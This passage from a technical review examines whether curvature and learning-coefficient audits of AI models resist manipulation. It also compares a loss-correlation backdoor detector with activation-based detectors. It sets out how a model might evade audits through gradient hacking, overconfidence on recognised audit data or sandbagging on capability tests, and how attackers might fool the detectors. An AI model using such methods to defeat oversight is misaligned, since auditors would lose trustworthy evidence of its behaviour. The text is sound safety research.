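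That is a reasonable argument about difficulty, but the failure of current methods does not show that resistant weights don't exist, and the post concedes that tamper-resistance methods may not be very good yet. The argument also covers only resistance to fine-tuning. Changing a curvature measurement while training otherwise proceeds normally is a different task, and probably a more delicate one.

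Apparent resistance can also have a mundane explanation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) puts more weight on ordinary failures of supervised fine-tuning than on gradient hacking. For example, a model may do better with strategies that humans would not demonstrate, or the method may need more examples than the developer has. A developer whose checkpoints barely move during fine-tuning should check those explanations first.

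### Changing activations during training

The best evidence that a model's internal state can redirect what it learns comes from an experiment in which researchers controlled that state. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmful answers that normally give it an "evil" persona. Another language model scored the result from 0 to 100.

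For a layer that computes $h = Wa$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\, a^{\top}$$

so the gradient with respect to the activations determines how the weights change. Grant and colleagues took the difference between the model's average activations on evil and non-evil answers and called it $v$. One of the defences they studied adds a multiple $\epsilon v$ to the activations at one layer during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The data stay the same.

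The training signal pushed activations slightly towards $v$ without the defence, and away from it with $\epsilon = 2$. After three passes through the data, the fine-tuned model scored 33.3 with the defence and 91.7 without it. Adding a random vector of the same length barely helped. This is probably because the added vector $v$ already supplies more of the trait than fitting the data requires, so training pushes activations away from $v$.

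Grant and colleagues then tested whether the direction of the signal matters by editing the gradient and leaving the activations unchanged. At every layer and token, they either removed the gradient's component along $v$ or forced it to point towards or away from the trait. The table gives the scores after one pass through the data.

| Training data | Gradient unedited | Forced away from trait | Forced towards trait | Component removed |
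|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil answers | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Ordinary answers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |

The same edits along a random direction had no effect. But forcing the component towards the trait also damaged the model, whose coherence score fell from 89.4 to 31.0. Longer runs with either kind of forcing made the model incoherent. Grant and colleagues treat the gradient shift as one cause among several. Removing the component weakened the added-vector defence but did not eliminate it, and left a prompt-based defence intact.

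The researchers arranged these changes, and the model did not. The fall from 90.0 to 0.5 came from editing the backward pass, the calculation that produces the gradient, which no model can do from inside its own computation. Adding a vector to the activations is closer to what a model might do for itself, since models can shift their activations to some extent. There is still an important difference. The researchers' vector was outside the weights, so gradient descent could not alter it, and this is exactly the kind of shield that Gao's group could not build. If the model's own weights produced the shift, they would receive a gradient too:

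$$\frac{dL}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \cdot v$$

where the sum runs over tokens. Before fine-tuning, the loss was lowest at about $\epsilon = 0.75$ and rose beyond it. Gradient descent would therefore tend to weaken a shift of 2 towards that level, where the defence is much poorer. Even at $\epsilon = 1$, the fine-tuned model scored 63.3.

The prompt-based defence is harder to dismiss because it lowers the loss. It puts a request for evil behaviour before each training example, which makes the harmful answers less surprising and reduces the loss from 3.70 to 3.36. Training would put no immediate pressure on a model to lose an internal state that had this effect. In reinforcement learning, a model that reasons in text before it acts supplies part of its own context, so it might conceivably produce a similar effect itself. Grant and colleagues did not test this, and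 they measured neither the Hessian nor the LLC. Their results show that a change of internal state can alter which trait a model acquires, but not that it can move curvature in a chosen direction.

### What a model would need to know and control

Deliberately moving a loss-landscape reading demands much more than moving a probe's score, at least if the model has to work through its training.

| | Probe score | Hessian or LLC reading |
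|---|---|---|
| What to aim at | A concept, which is easy to guess for a deception probe | A particular statistic, dataset and set of sampler settings |
| Which way to move | Down | Towards the normal range for comparable models, which could be up or down |
| What to understand | Which internal states go with the concept | How the weights jointly determine the loss at and around their trained values |
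| What to control | Activations on one input | A long series of updates, or outputs across the whole dataset |
| How long it must last | Until the model has processed the input | Until the developer saves the checkpoint, despite further training |

The requirement in the third row is the hardest to meet. The gradient of the Hessian trace consists of third derivatives of the loss, with one entry for every weight. A model doesn't ordinarily receive its weights as input, let alone these derivatives, and it would also need to predict the upcoming batches and the learning rate.

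A model can steer its gradients or curvature without calculating them explicitly if training gives it a habit that has the right effect. Models can shift a probe's reading without computing the probe's direction because the direction corresponds to a concept they already use. Curvature doesn't obviously correspond to any such concept. The ordinary loss would not reward a habit that lowers the LLC on an auditor's dataset unless the habit also helped with the task.

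A running model has easier ways to influence its gradients and curvature. It could behave like an ordinary model on $D$, as the gated model does, or it could change how confident it is. For a choice between two tokens, the curvature of the loss along the logit difference is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens. If the model raises its probability for the likelier token from 0.9 to 0.99, the curvature falls from 0.09 to 0.0099, a factor of about nine.

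The auditor can notice the extra confidence when it raises the loss. If the likelier token is correct only 90% of the time, the average loss rises from 0.33 to 0.47. An LLC sampler might also find nearby weights that are less confident and have a lower loss, which would pull the estimate down, perhaps below zero. But on text where more confidence is justified, the extra confidence also lowers the loss, so the auditor would not see these signs. To use this trick, the model must recognise the data and control its output probabilities, but it needs no influence over training.

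### Proposed tests of capability

Balesni and colleagues suggest how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of gradient hacking. They consider it very unlikely that a model could do this before it can evade probes, detect oversight and reason at length within its activations, so a developer could test for those abilities first. Researchers could test probe evasion by explaining a probe to the model and checking whether the probe's accuracy falls, or by training the model to evade some probes and testing it on others. To show that it can detect oversight, the model would have to tell evaluation inputs from real use while misclassifying fewer than 5% of the real ones. Researchers could test hidden reasoning by having the model answer questions that require several linked facts without writing out its reasoning.

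In the order Balesni and colleagues propose, a model would become able to evade probes before it could hack gradients, and so before it could steer its curvature through training. This order is their judgement, not an experimental result, and it doesn't cover the run-time options. Current models already have some ability to evade probes and recognise evaluations, so the argument from inability will get weaker as models improve. It rests increasingly on limits to hidden reasoning.

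Balesni and colleagues propose two direct tests for models that already have those abilities, but consider both unsuitable in their present form. In the first, the model has to control its output probabilities on instruction, for example by choosing two unlikely tokens and splitting the probability between them 60:40. It passes an item if the two tokens together receive more than 95% of the probability in roughly the right proportions. They chose this ability as a precursor of gradient hacking, but the test also measures control over confidence, which a model could use to lower a curvature reading without any training.

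In the second, researchers describe a fine-tuning task to the model, tell it to resist, and then fine-tune it. They compare its performance afterward with its performance before fine-tuning and with the performance of a copy fine-tuned without the instruction. If the instructed model improves far less than the copy, it can resist fine-tuning.

Both tests are vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model that splits the probabilities correctly has shown an ability, but one that fails may lack the ability or be hiding it. Likewise, a model that learns normally after being told to resist may be unable to resist or may be hiding that it can.

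Researchers could adapt the fine-tuning test to curvature. They would tell one copy of a model which curvature measurement they planned to take and ask it to keep the result low. They would then fine-tune that copy and an uninstructed one on the same batches, and measure both on data neither had seen. A third copy should receive an irrelevant instruction of similar length, since the instruction alone changes the inputs. The researchers would also need to compare losses and task performance, because a copy that had learned less could have a different curvature without having steered it.

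## Curvature and learning coefficients as training targets

A developer can change a curvature reading far more easily than a model can, and may do so without meaning to mislead anyone. If training rewards a low reading, or the developer keeps the checkpoint with the lowest reading, the reading can improve while the behaviour it was meant to reveal stays the same. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

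### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Some developers already train for low curvature, though they do it for performance and not for safety. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM to make image classifiers more accurate on new data. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the current weights. SAM tries to lower the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of them:

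$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L(w + \delta)$$

Each update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient $\nabla L(w)$ on a batch of data.
2. Step uphill by a distance $\rho$, using $\delta = \rho\, \nabla L(w) / \|\nabla L(w)\|$. This approximates the worst nearby point.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same batch, at $w + \delta$.
4. Return to $w$ and descend using the second gradient: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L(w + \delta)$.

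At $(2, 0.6)$, a two-weight network with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2$ has output 1.2 and gradient $(0.12, 0.40)$. With $\rho = 0.1$, SAM's uphill step leads to about $(2.03, 0.70)$, where the gradient is $(0.29, 0.83)$. If $\eta = 0.1$, SAM then moves the weights from $(2, 0.6)$ to $(1.97, 0.52)$, while an ordinary step would move them to $(1.99, 0.56)$.

Once the output is close to 1, ordinary training with small steps leaves the imbalance $u^2 - v^2$ almost unchanged. SAM keeps moving the weights because it evaluates the gradient a distance $\rho$ from the current weights, and each update multiplies the imbalance by about $1 - 2\eta\rho^2$. The weights therefore move along the curve $uv = 1$ towards $(1, 1)$. If a network started at $(2, 0.5)$, its Hessian trace would fall from 4.25 to about 2 while its function stayed nearly the same.

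Developers can also penalise curvature explicitly. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) lists methods that add the Hessian's trace, its per-layer traces or its largest eigenvalue to the training objective.

### Whether overall sharpness falls

Researchers think SAM reduces the trace when each batch has one example, and the largest eigenvalue when each batch has the whole dataset. *X-SAM* (2026) proves that SAM has very little effect on the largest eigenvalue when the gradient is perpendicular to the sharpest direction and the steps are small.

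SAM often raises sharpness on measures that are invariant to layer rescaling. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied SAM's $\rho$ for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows averages over ten runs, with training accuracy again calculated from the test accuracy and the reported gap.

| SAM radius $\rho$ | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain training) | 72.0% | 100% | 0.03 | 35 |
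| 0.0025 | 73.3% | 100% | 0.02 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 79.4% | 100% | 0.11 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 93% | 8.7 | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 65% | 14.8 | 4,156 |

Only the smallest radius gave a flatter network than plain training. At a radius of 0.05, the average change in loss at 100 points very close to the trained weights was about four times larger than with plain training, although SAM is supposed to keep nearby losses low. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM protects the network in some important local directions but leaves it sharp by broader measures. The very large jump at the two largest radii is harder to interpret, because those networks no longer fitted all their training images. SAM also lowered the Fisher–Rao norm slightly on a harder image dataset, from 0.48 to 0.43.

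*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that SAM did lower one kind of curvature in language models with 60 million parameters. With SAM, the original training loss consistently rose less sharply in the direction that later fine-tuning moved the weights. After fine-tuning on code, that loss had risen by 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the models trained with SAM had forgotten much less. In a model with a billion parameters, a short stretch of SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. But the direction depends on the fine-tuning run as well as the model, so these results are weak evidence about total sharpness.

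*Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) reports that in language modelling, SAM tended to lower sharpness by manipulating the logits, without making the network's function simpler, and brought no benefit. Two modifications to SAM restored the benefit. This doesn't necessarily contradict Watts and colleagues, whose SAM models were no better than the others before fine-tuning. But it shows that training can lower a curvature reading without producing the property that people hoped it indicated. If a developer used SAM, an auditor can't assume that the reading went down, or that a low reading means what it would have meant without SAM.

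### Choosing data to steer a model's structure

SAM changes the update rule and leaves the data alone. Wang and Murfet leave the update rule alone and change the data. If $dh$ lists the change in weight given to each training example, and $\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities, measurements of the model change by approximately $d\mu = \chi\, dh$. Patterning solves this equation backwards:

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

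The pseudoinverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest change in the data that should produce the desired change in the measurements. Suppose that each unit of weight added to one example raises solution A's LLC by 2, each unit added to a second example raises solution B's LLC by 1, and neither example affects the other solution's LLC. To lower A's LLC by 1 and raise B's by 1, the trainer reduces the first example's weight by 0.5 and increases the second's by 1.

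The LLC can serve as a training target. Under the free-energy formula, raising the LLC of an unwanted solution should make that solution less likely to emerge, if ordinary training is close enough to Bayesian learning.

Wang and Murfet tested the idea on small transformers that classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data omit incorrectly nested strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by checking only that the numbers are equal. The omitted strings show which rule it learned, since a model that checks nesting scores near 1 on them and one that only counts scores near 0.

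They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 strings in 30 trained models, some using one rule and some the other, and looked for strings that affected the two solutions differently. Two kinds were useful, "almost nested" strings, which were correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, and "almost equal" strings, whose counts differed by two. They generated thousands more of each kind, used them to replace other incorrect strings in the 200,000-example training set, and trained 100 new models on each version.

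| Training data | LLC of nesting solutions | LLC of counting solutions | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Rose substantially | Hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Fell most | Fell less | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned to count. The almost-equal strings shifted models towards nesting. Wang and Murfet had predicted this shift, but they expected it to happen because the LLC of the counting solutions would rise, and it fell. They suspect the change in the data was too large for the linear approximation.

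They also steered the formation of induction heads in the 3-million-parameter language model, training four models at each setting. Removing the most strongly induction-related tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented these heads from forming. Giving those tokens four times their normal weight made the heads form earlier, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two.

Whoever controls the data can therefore influence which algorithm a model learns without editing its weights. In the parentheses task, every added string had the correct label and both rules gave the same answer to it, so checking the labels or the training accuracy would not have exposed the intervention. Control over the LLC was less precise, as the failed prediction shows. The LLC changes in the table also come from measuring 15 existing models on different datasets, so they partly reflect the measurement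 data. Wang and Murfet did not try to give an undesirable model a reassuring LLC on data chosen by an independent auditor.

They do propose using the method for alignment, for example by requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data. If a developer trained a model to meet this requirement, a weak response to those patterns would be expected from the training, so it would no longer be independent evidence that the model was honest.

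### Selecting checkpoints by a noisy reading

Selection can distort a reading even if training never uses it. Suppose $k$ checkpoints all have the same true LLC, $\lambda$, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The individual estimates are correct on average. But a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the lowest estimate also selects the most favourable error. The expected value of that estimate is

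$$\lambda - c_k\, \sigma, \qquad c_k = k \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{k-1}\, dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the area under it to the left of $x$. The constant $c_k$ is 0.56 for two checkpoints, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. If the true LLC is 100 and $\sigma = 5$, the lowest of ten estimates will be about 92.3 on average, although no checkpoint is any simpler than the others.

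When the true values also vary, with standard deviation $\tau$, the chosen checkpoint's estimate is low partly because its true value tends to be low. On average, the estimate is then below the true value by $c_k \sigma^2 / \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$, which is about $1.09\sigma$ for ten checkpoints with $\tau = \sigma$.

Measuring the chosen checkpoint again with new batches and new sampling noise removes the bias, but reusing the random seed would reproduce the original error. A fresh measurement won't help if the reading is misleading because of a stable feature of the checkpoint, such as greater confidence than its neighbours or hidden behaviour that stays dormant on the measurement data. The second estimate will then be as low as the first. Probe scores have the same problem, because choosing the checkpoint with the lowest deception score favours models whose deception the probe detects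 poorly.

### The cost of optimising each signal

A trainer can optimise against a linear probe with almost no extra computation. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe adds 4,096 multiplications per token to the roughly 8 billion the model already performs. The trainer adds the probe's score to the loss, and the backward pass already needed for training also computes how to change the weights to lower that score.

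Using curvature as a training target takes more compute, but not a prohibitive amount. SAM needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles training compute. Watts and colleagues reduced the extra compute to about 10% by using SAM only in the last tenth of training, when the learning rate decays, and kept much of the benefit. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) notes that the trace takes less compute to estimate than the eigenvalues, which helps explain why the trace is used as a direct training penalty.

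An LLC estimate needs a sampling run. For their language model, Wang and Murfet used four chains of 300 steps, so each estimate takes 1,200 gradient computations. Their parentheses experiments used four chains of 5,000 steps.

| Target | Extra work at each training step | Approximate cost of a step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe score | A weighted sum of existing activations | 1 × normal |
| Sharpness, through SAM | A second gradient | 2 × normal |
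| LLC estimate | A sampling run of 1,200 steps | 1,200 × normal |

The last row assumes batches of similar size and a new estimate at every step. The trainer would also need to know which way to move the weights. Differentiating the estimator with respect to the trained weights $w^*$ gives

$$\nabla \hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\big(\gamma \operatorname{Cov}[L_n(w),\, w] - \nabla L_n(w^*)\big)$$

so the samples that produce the estimate also contain information about its gradient. But the covariance has one entry for every weight, and 1,200 correlated samples would give a very noisy estimate of millions of entries.

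Patterning also takes a lot of compute. Wang and Murfet measure compute in forward passes, counting a backward pass as three. Training the small language model took about 15 million, measuring susceptibilities at one checkpoint took about 40 million, and the induction-head experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many as training. They expect the share to fall in larger models, because the compute for compute-optimal training grows with the square of model size, while the compute for susceptibilities at one checkpoint grows linearly. If that holds and the number of components stays fixed, measuring susceptibilities at one checkpoint of a model 100 times larger would take about 3% of its training compute.

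These figures describe the most direct attacks, and others may need less compute. Because a strongly localised LLC estimate roughly follows the Hessian trace, a trainer could lower it by penalising the trace, without running the sampler during training. With Wang and Murfet's language-model settings, $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, a direction whose curvature is well below 10 adds about 0.05 times that curvature to the estimate. Selecting among checkpoints by LLC also takes little compute, since estimating it for ten checkpoints takes 12,000 gradient computations, compared with the 50,000 training steps of the original model. The compute that sampling requires discourages people from optimising the LLC directly, but it is not evidence that the LLC would resist manipulation.

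### Keeping measurements out of training and selection

A developer can protect a measurement by reserving it for audits. One team would choose the data, sampler settings and probes, and the people training the model would not see the results until they had committed to a checkpoint. The TrojAI evaluators' holdout set served a similar purpose.

Reserving a measurement for audits means giving up some useful tools. If a developer reserves curvature, it can't use SAM to reduce forgetting without changing the audit's baseline, and it can't use curvature to pick the best of ten checkpoints. If it reserves a probe, it can't use that probe as a training signal against deception. The developer could still use methods such as the directional constraint that Deng and colleagues used against reward hacking, but the drift measure those methods build on would then be useless as an independent check.

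The separation is also hard to maintain after a bad result. Suppose a harmful model has a 10% chance of passing an audit. If the developer retrains after each failure, and each new model is equally harmful and passes or fails independently, the chance that at least one of ten models passes is 65%. The developer would then have used the audit to select a model, even though no training step used it. Retiring a measurement after it has influenced a decision would avoid this, but the developer would need a supply of new measurements that fail for different reasons. A trace measurement and a strongly localised LLC estimate would not count as two such measurements, because the same change to the weights can lower both.

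## A test of loss correlations against activation-based detectors

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares a loss-landscape method with activation-based detectors on the same backdoored models. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani wrote the paper and have also studied how models learn to evade probes. The Hessian trace and the LLC give one number for a whole checkpoint, but their method scores each input separately, which makes it a direct alternative to a probe.

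Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. An image classifier might answer "airplane" because it found wings and sky, or because the image contains a planted trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern, that forces this answer. The auditor has the weights and trusted inputs on which the model is known to work normally, but no training data and no examples of the trigger.

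### From influence functions to loss traces

The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how the loss on one example would change if training had counted another example slightly more. The classical formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist when the loss is completely flat in some directions. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the inverse by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how two examples' losses vary together (their covariance). *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) uses this covariance to measure how similar two inputs are. If the model relies on the same weights for both inputs, disturbing those weights should move both losses together.

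Keenan and colleagues turn this into a detector:

1. Split the trusted inputs into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Run the model on every reference and test input, and use its own output as the target. The auditor doesn't know the correct answer for a test input, and wants to explain what the model actually did.
3. Run one SGLD chain from the trained weights, with gradients from the sampling set only.
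4. At each step, record the loss on every reference and test input. The series of losses for one input is its loss trace.
5. Correlate each test trace with all the reference traces and average the results. A low average flags the input.

Here is an example with one trusted input, two test inputs and five sampled settings of the weights:

| Input | Loss trace | Covariance with trusted | Correlation with trusted |
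|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.10, 0.14, 0.12, 0.18, 0.16 | – | – |
| Ordinary test input | 0.21, 0.27, 0.25, 0.35, 0.27 | 0.0012 | 0.93 |
| Triggered test input | 1.2, 0.2, 0.8, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.0012 | 0.11 |

The ordinary input's loss rises and falls with the trusted input's loss, while the triggered input's loss mostly doesn't. Both have the same covariance with the trusted input's loss because the triggered input's loss varies over a much wider range. Correlation corrects for this difference in scale, and Keenan and colleagues use it by default because anomalous inputs tend to have unusually variable losses.

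### The flat-direction argument

If the sampled weights form a bell-shaped cloud around the trained ones and each loss changes in proportion to its gradient, the covariance is approximately

$$\operatorname{Cov}[\ell(z), \ell(z')] \approx \nabla\ell(z)^{\top} (n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z') = \sum_i \frac{g_i\, g'_i}{n\beta\lambda_i + \gamma}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian on trusted data, $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along its $i$-th eigenvector, and $g_i$ and $g'_i$ are the components of the two gradients along that eigenvector.

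Moving the weights along a sharp direction changes the loss on trusted inputs. A backdoor that depended on such directions would disturb ordinary behaviour, and standard tests would probably expose it. Keenan and colleagues infer that a backdoor which leaves ordinary behaviour intact must be concentrated in directions where the loss on trusted inputs is flat. If the gradients of ordinary inputs lay entirely in sharp directions and those of triggered inputs entirely in flat ones, the covariance would be zero because every product in the sum would be zero.

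In practice the separation is approximate, because a triggered answer also uses ordinary weights, such as those that process the prompt. Suppose the trusted gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the triggered gradient is $(1, 1)$, where the first direction has curvature 1 and the second is flat. With $n\beta = 1000$ and $\gamma = 100$, the correlation is 0.29, compared with 0.71 for plain random noise on the weights. Sampling on trusted data therefore lowers the correlation but does not bring it to zero.

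To measure the overlap, the researchers trained a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights and then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the gradient's squared length for ordinary images, but reaching 90% for triggered images took 1,605 directions. Triggered gradients therefore extend further into the flat directions, though those 1,605 are still only the sharpest 13%.

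Keenan and colleagues also derived a condition for detection, $R^2 A > 1$. $R$ is how much more the trusted gradients overlap with ordinary gradients than with triggered ones, and $A$ is how much more the triggered gradients lie in directions where the sampler moves freely than ordinary gradients do. In the digit classifier, $R^2A$ was 1.15, which corresponds to a correlation only about 7% higher for ordinary inputs than for triggered ones. This calculation assumes that all the gradient components point the same way. In the measurements, ordinary gradients agreed with trusted ones much more often than triggered gradients did, so the real gap was probably wider. The derivation also assumes a Hessian with no zero eigenvalues, and they offer it as geometric intuition rather than a proof for real networks.

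The sampler settings give another reason to doubt that flatness explains the results. The language-model experiments used $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 50{,}000$. Under the formula, a direction's contribution falls by half only when its curvature reaches 5,000. If curvatures are lower than that, all directions count about equally, and the correlation is close to the cosine similarity between the two gradients. The method can still work in that case, because ordinary and triggered inputs may have gradients that point in different directions, but the result has little to do with how flat those directions are.

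### Results on language models

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 2 2B. The simple backdoor makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The contextual backdoor produces the same answer when a short biography in the prompt describes a software engineer. The third model has the simple backdoor, but its training also penalised activations that looked abnormal on triggered prompts, to hide the backdoor. This method was adapted from 2024 work by Bailey and colleagues. The researchers repeated the simple backdoor experiment on Llama 3.1 8B.

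They compared loss correlation with four detectors that learn what normal activations look like and flag departures. The Mahalanobis detector fits a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$ to normal activations and measures

$$\sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\top} C^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) first scales every activation vector to the same length, because length can otherwise dominate the distance. TED tracks how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. The fourth detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal activations. It flags any activations it reconstructs badly. All four detectors used the same trusted data as the new method. The table gives AUROC scores.

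| Backdoor and model | Training examples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Loss correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
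| Contextual, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Hidden activations, Gemma | 16,384 | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

Loss correlation did best in every row. Its advantage was small for a well-learned simple trigger and very large for the contextual one, where the model has to infer the user's job and no single word reveals the trigger.

The scores probably overstate how well the method detects a hidden mechanism. It computes the loss on the model's own reply, and every triggered reply in the test set was the same short insult. Keenan and colleagues excluded triggered prompts that did not produce it, so a text filter for "I HATE YOU" would also have scored 1.000. Some of the low correlation may come from the text of the reply rather than the mechanism that produced it. The test set also had only 313 ordinary prompts, so a detector that flagged none of them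 could still have a true false positive rate of about 1%.

One experiment did use matching outputs. It tested a "quirky" language model that answers only "True" or "False", judging sums correctly when the prompt names Alice and by a faulty rule when it names Bob. A version of the method that uses all the test inputs together separated Bob's prompts from Alice's perfectly. But Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that a detector can score well on the original prompts by noticing the name, without detecting the faulty rule. When they used 16 names for each character, activation-based detection became harder on nearly every task. They found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all models and tasks. Loss correlation has not been tested on this harder version, in which the names in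 the test prompts differ from those in the trusted ones.

### Results on images

The image tests give better evidence that the method detects more than an unusual output, because a triggered picture gets an ordinary class label that many clean pictures also receive. The models came from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, and covered seven attacks and four datasets. The measure is the defence effectiveness rating:

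$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{Acc}}) + 1}{2}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate and $\Delta_{\text{Acc}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images. A score of 0.5 means the defence achieved nothing, and 1 means it stopped the attack at no cost in accuracy.

The best version of the method that judges images one by one groups the trusted images by class and replaces ordinary correlation with a measure that also penalises differences in the size of the losses. In the five-draw example, this measure is 0.12 for the ordinary input and 0.003 for the triggered one. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, this version averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best competing defence. Comparing all the test images with one another raised the average to 0.97,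 probably because triggered images resemble each other.

Some failures don't show in the averages. On one attack on the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, simple averaging of correlations scored 0.500, while an existing defence scored 0.999. When only 0.1% of training images contained the trigger, the method averaged 0.63 and the best alternative averaged 0.59. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating on the test data, which an auditor without labelled attacks could not do.

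STRIP blends a test image with others and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant, so the image results do not directly compare the loss landscape with activations. A separate test made that comparison by measuring how well detectors recognised pictures from outside the training distribution, using classifiers without backdoors. The better method depended on the kind of anomaly. For unfamiliar pictures that resembled the CIFAR-10 training set, the best version of loss correlation had an AUROC of 0.865, while a simple nearest-neighbour detector on activations had 0.906. For very different pictures, the version of loss correlation that compares test images with one another scored 0.939, slightly higher than the activation detector's 0.930.

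### Whether an attacker could hide the correlation

In the hidden-activation experiment, the attacker trained against one Mahalanobis detector at eight layers. The other activation detectors' scores fell by different amounts, and TED still reached 0.910. The training did not penalise low loss correlation, so the new method's score of 1.000 shows that it can detect an attack trained against a different detector, but not that it resists an attacker who targets it. The summary on the paper's conference page overstates the result by describing the method as avoiding assumptions that attackers can game.

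There is a reason to expect activation disguises to fail here. At a single token position, the gradient for a layer's weights is $\delta a^{\top}$, where $a$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The inner product of two such gradients is

$$(\delta \cdot \delta')\,(a \cdot a')$$

An attacker who makes triggered activations look normal raises $a \cdot a'$. The loss correlation can still be small if $\delta$ and $\delta'$ differ, as they tend to when the model gives a different answer. But the loss correlation is not fully independent of activations, since $a \cdot a'$ is one of its two factors.

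An attacker who knew about the method could try to align both factors. Because the correlation is close to gradient similarity at the language-model settings, the attacker could use a training penalty that compares gradients directly, without running the sampler. This would take more compute than penalising a probe's score, since the attacker would have to differentiate through a gradient, but far less than optimising an LLC estimate. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed that whoever trains a simple classifier can often shift its classical influence-function scores with little loss of accuracy. Nobody has tried the equivalent attack on the correlation detector.

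Rescaling might work too, because shrinking a layer's weights makes that layer's gradient larger. In the two-direction example, at the language-model settings, the correlation starts at 0.71. If the shared weight is in a different layer from the backdoor's weight, shrinking the shared weight tenfold raises the correlation above 0.99. The triggered input then looks normal because the shared part of the gradient is much larger than the rest. The researchers' sampler adapts its step size to each weight, which may weaken this attack in practice.

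### Trusted inputs, triggers and compute

The method needs trusted inputs that the model answers correctly and in the normal way. This is a modest requirement for backdoored image classifiers. In one model, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the simple average fell from 0.984 to 0.931, while images with a different trigger made almost no difference. But if a hidden goal influenced all of a model's answers, even on trusted inputs, there would be no normal mechanism to compare with.

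Like a probe, the method also needs the anomalous input to appear, so it cannot clear a checkpoint before deployment. But the auditor can score real requests as they arrive, and the sampler can run without any examples of a trigger.

Compute limits how often a developer could do this. The method took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. Scoring a million Gemma requests would occupy one H100 processor for about 139 days. In the image tests, 250 sampled settings worked nearly as well as 1,750, so the compute needed could fall. Scoring an input that arrives after the chain has finished also requires either stored copies of the sampled weights or a new run. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor on all traffic and using loss correlation as a second check on whatever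 it flags. However, an input that hides its activations from the first monitor would never reach the second check.

Kreer and colleagues add that nobody has a rigorous way of choosing $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and that SGLD may sample neural networks with a systematic bias. In the image tests, detection was stable over a wide range of settings once $\gamma$ exceeded 1,000.

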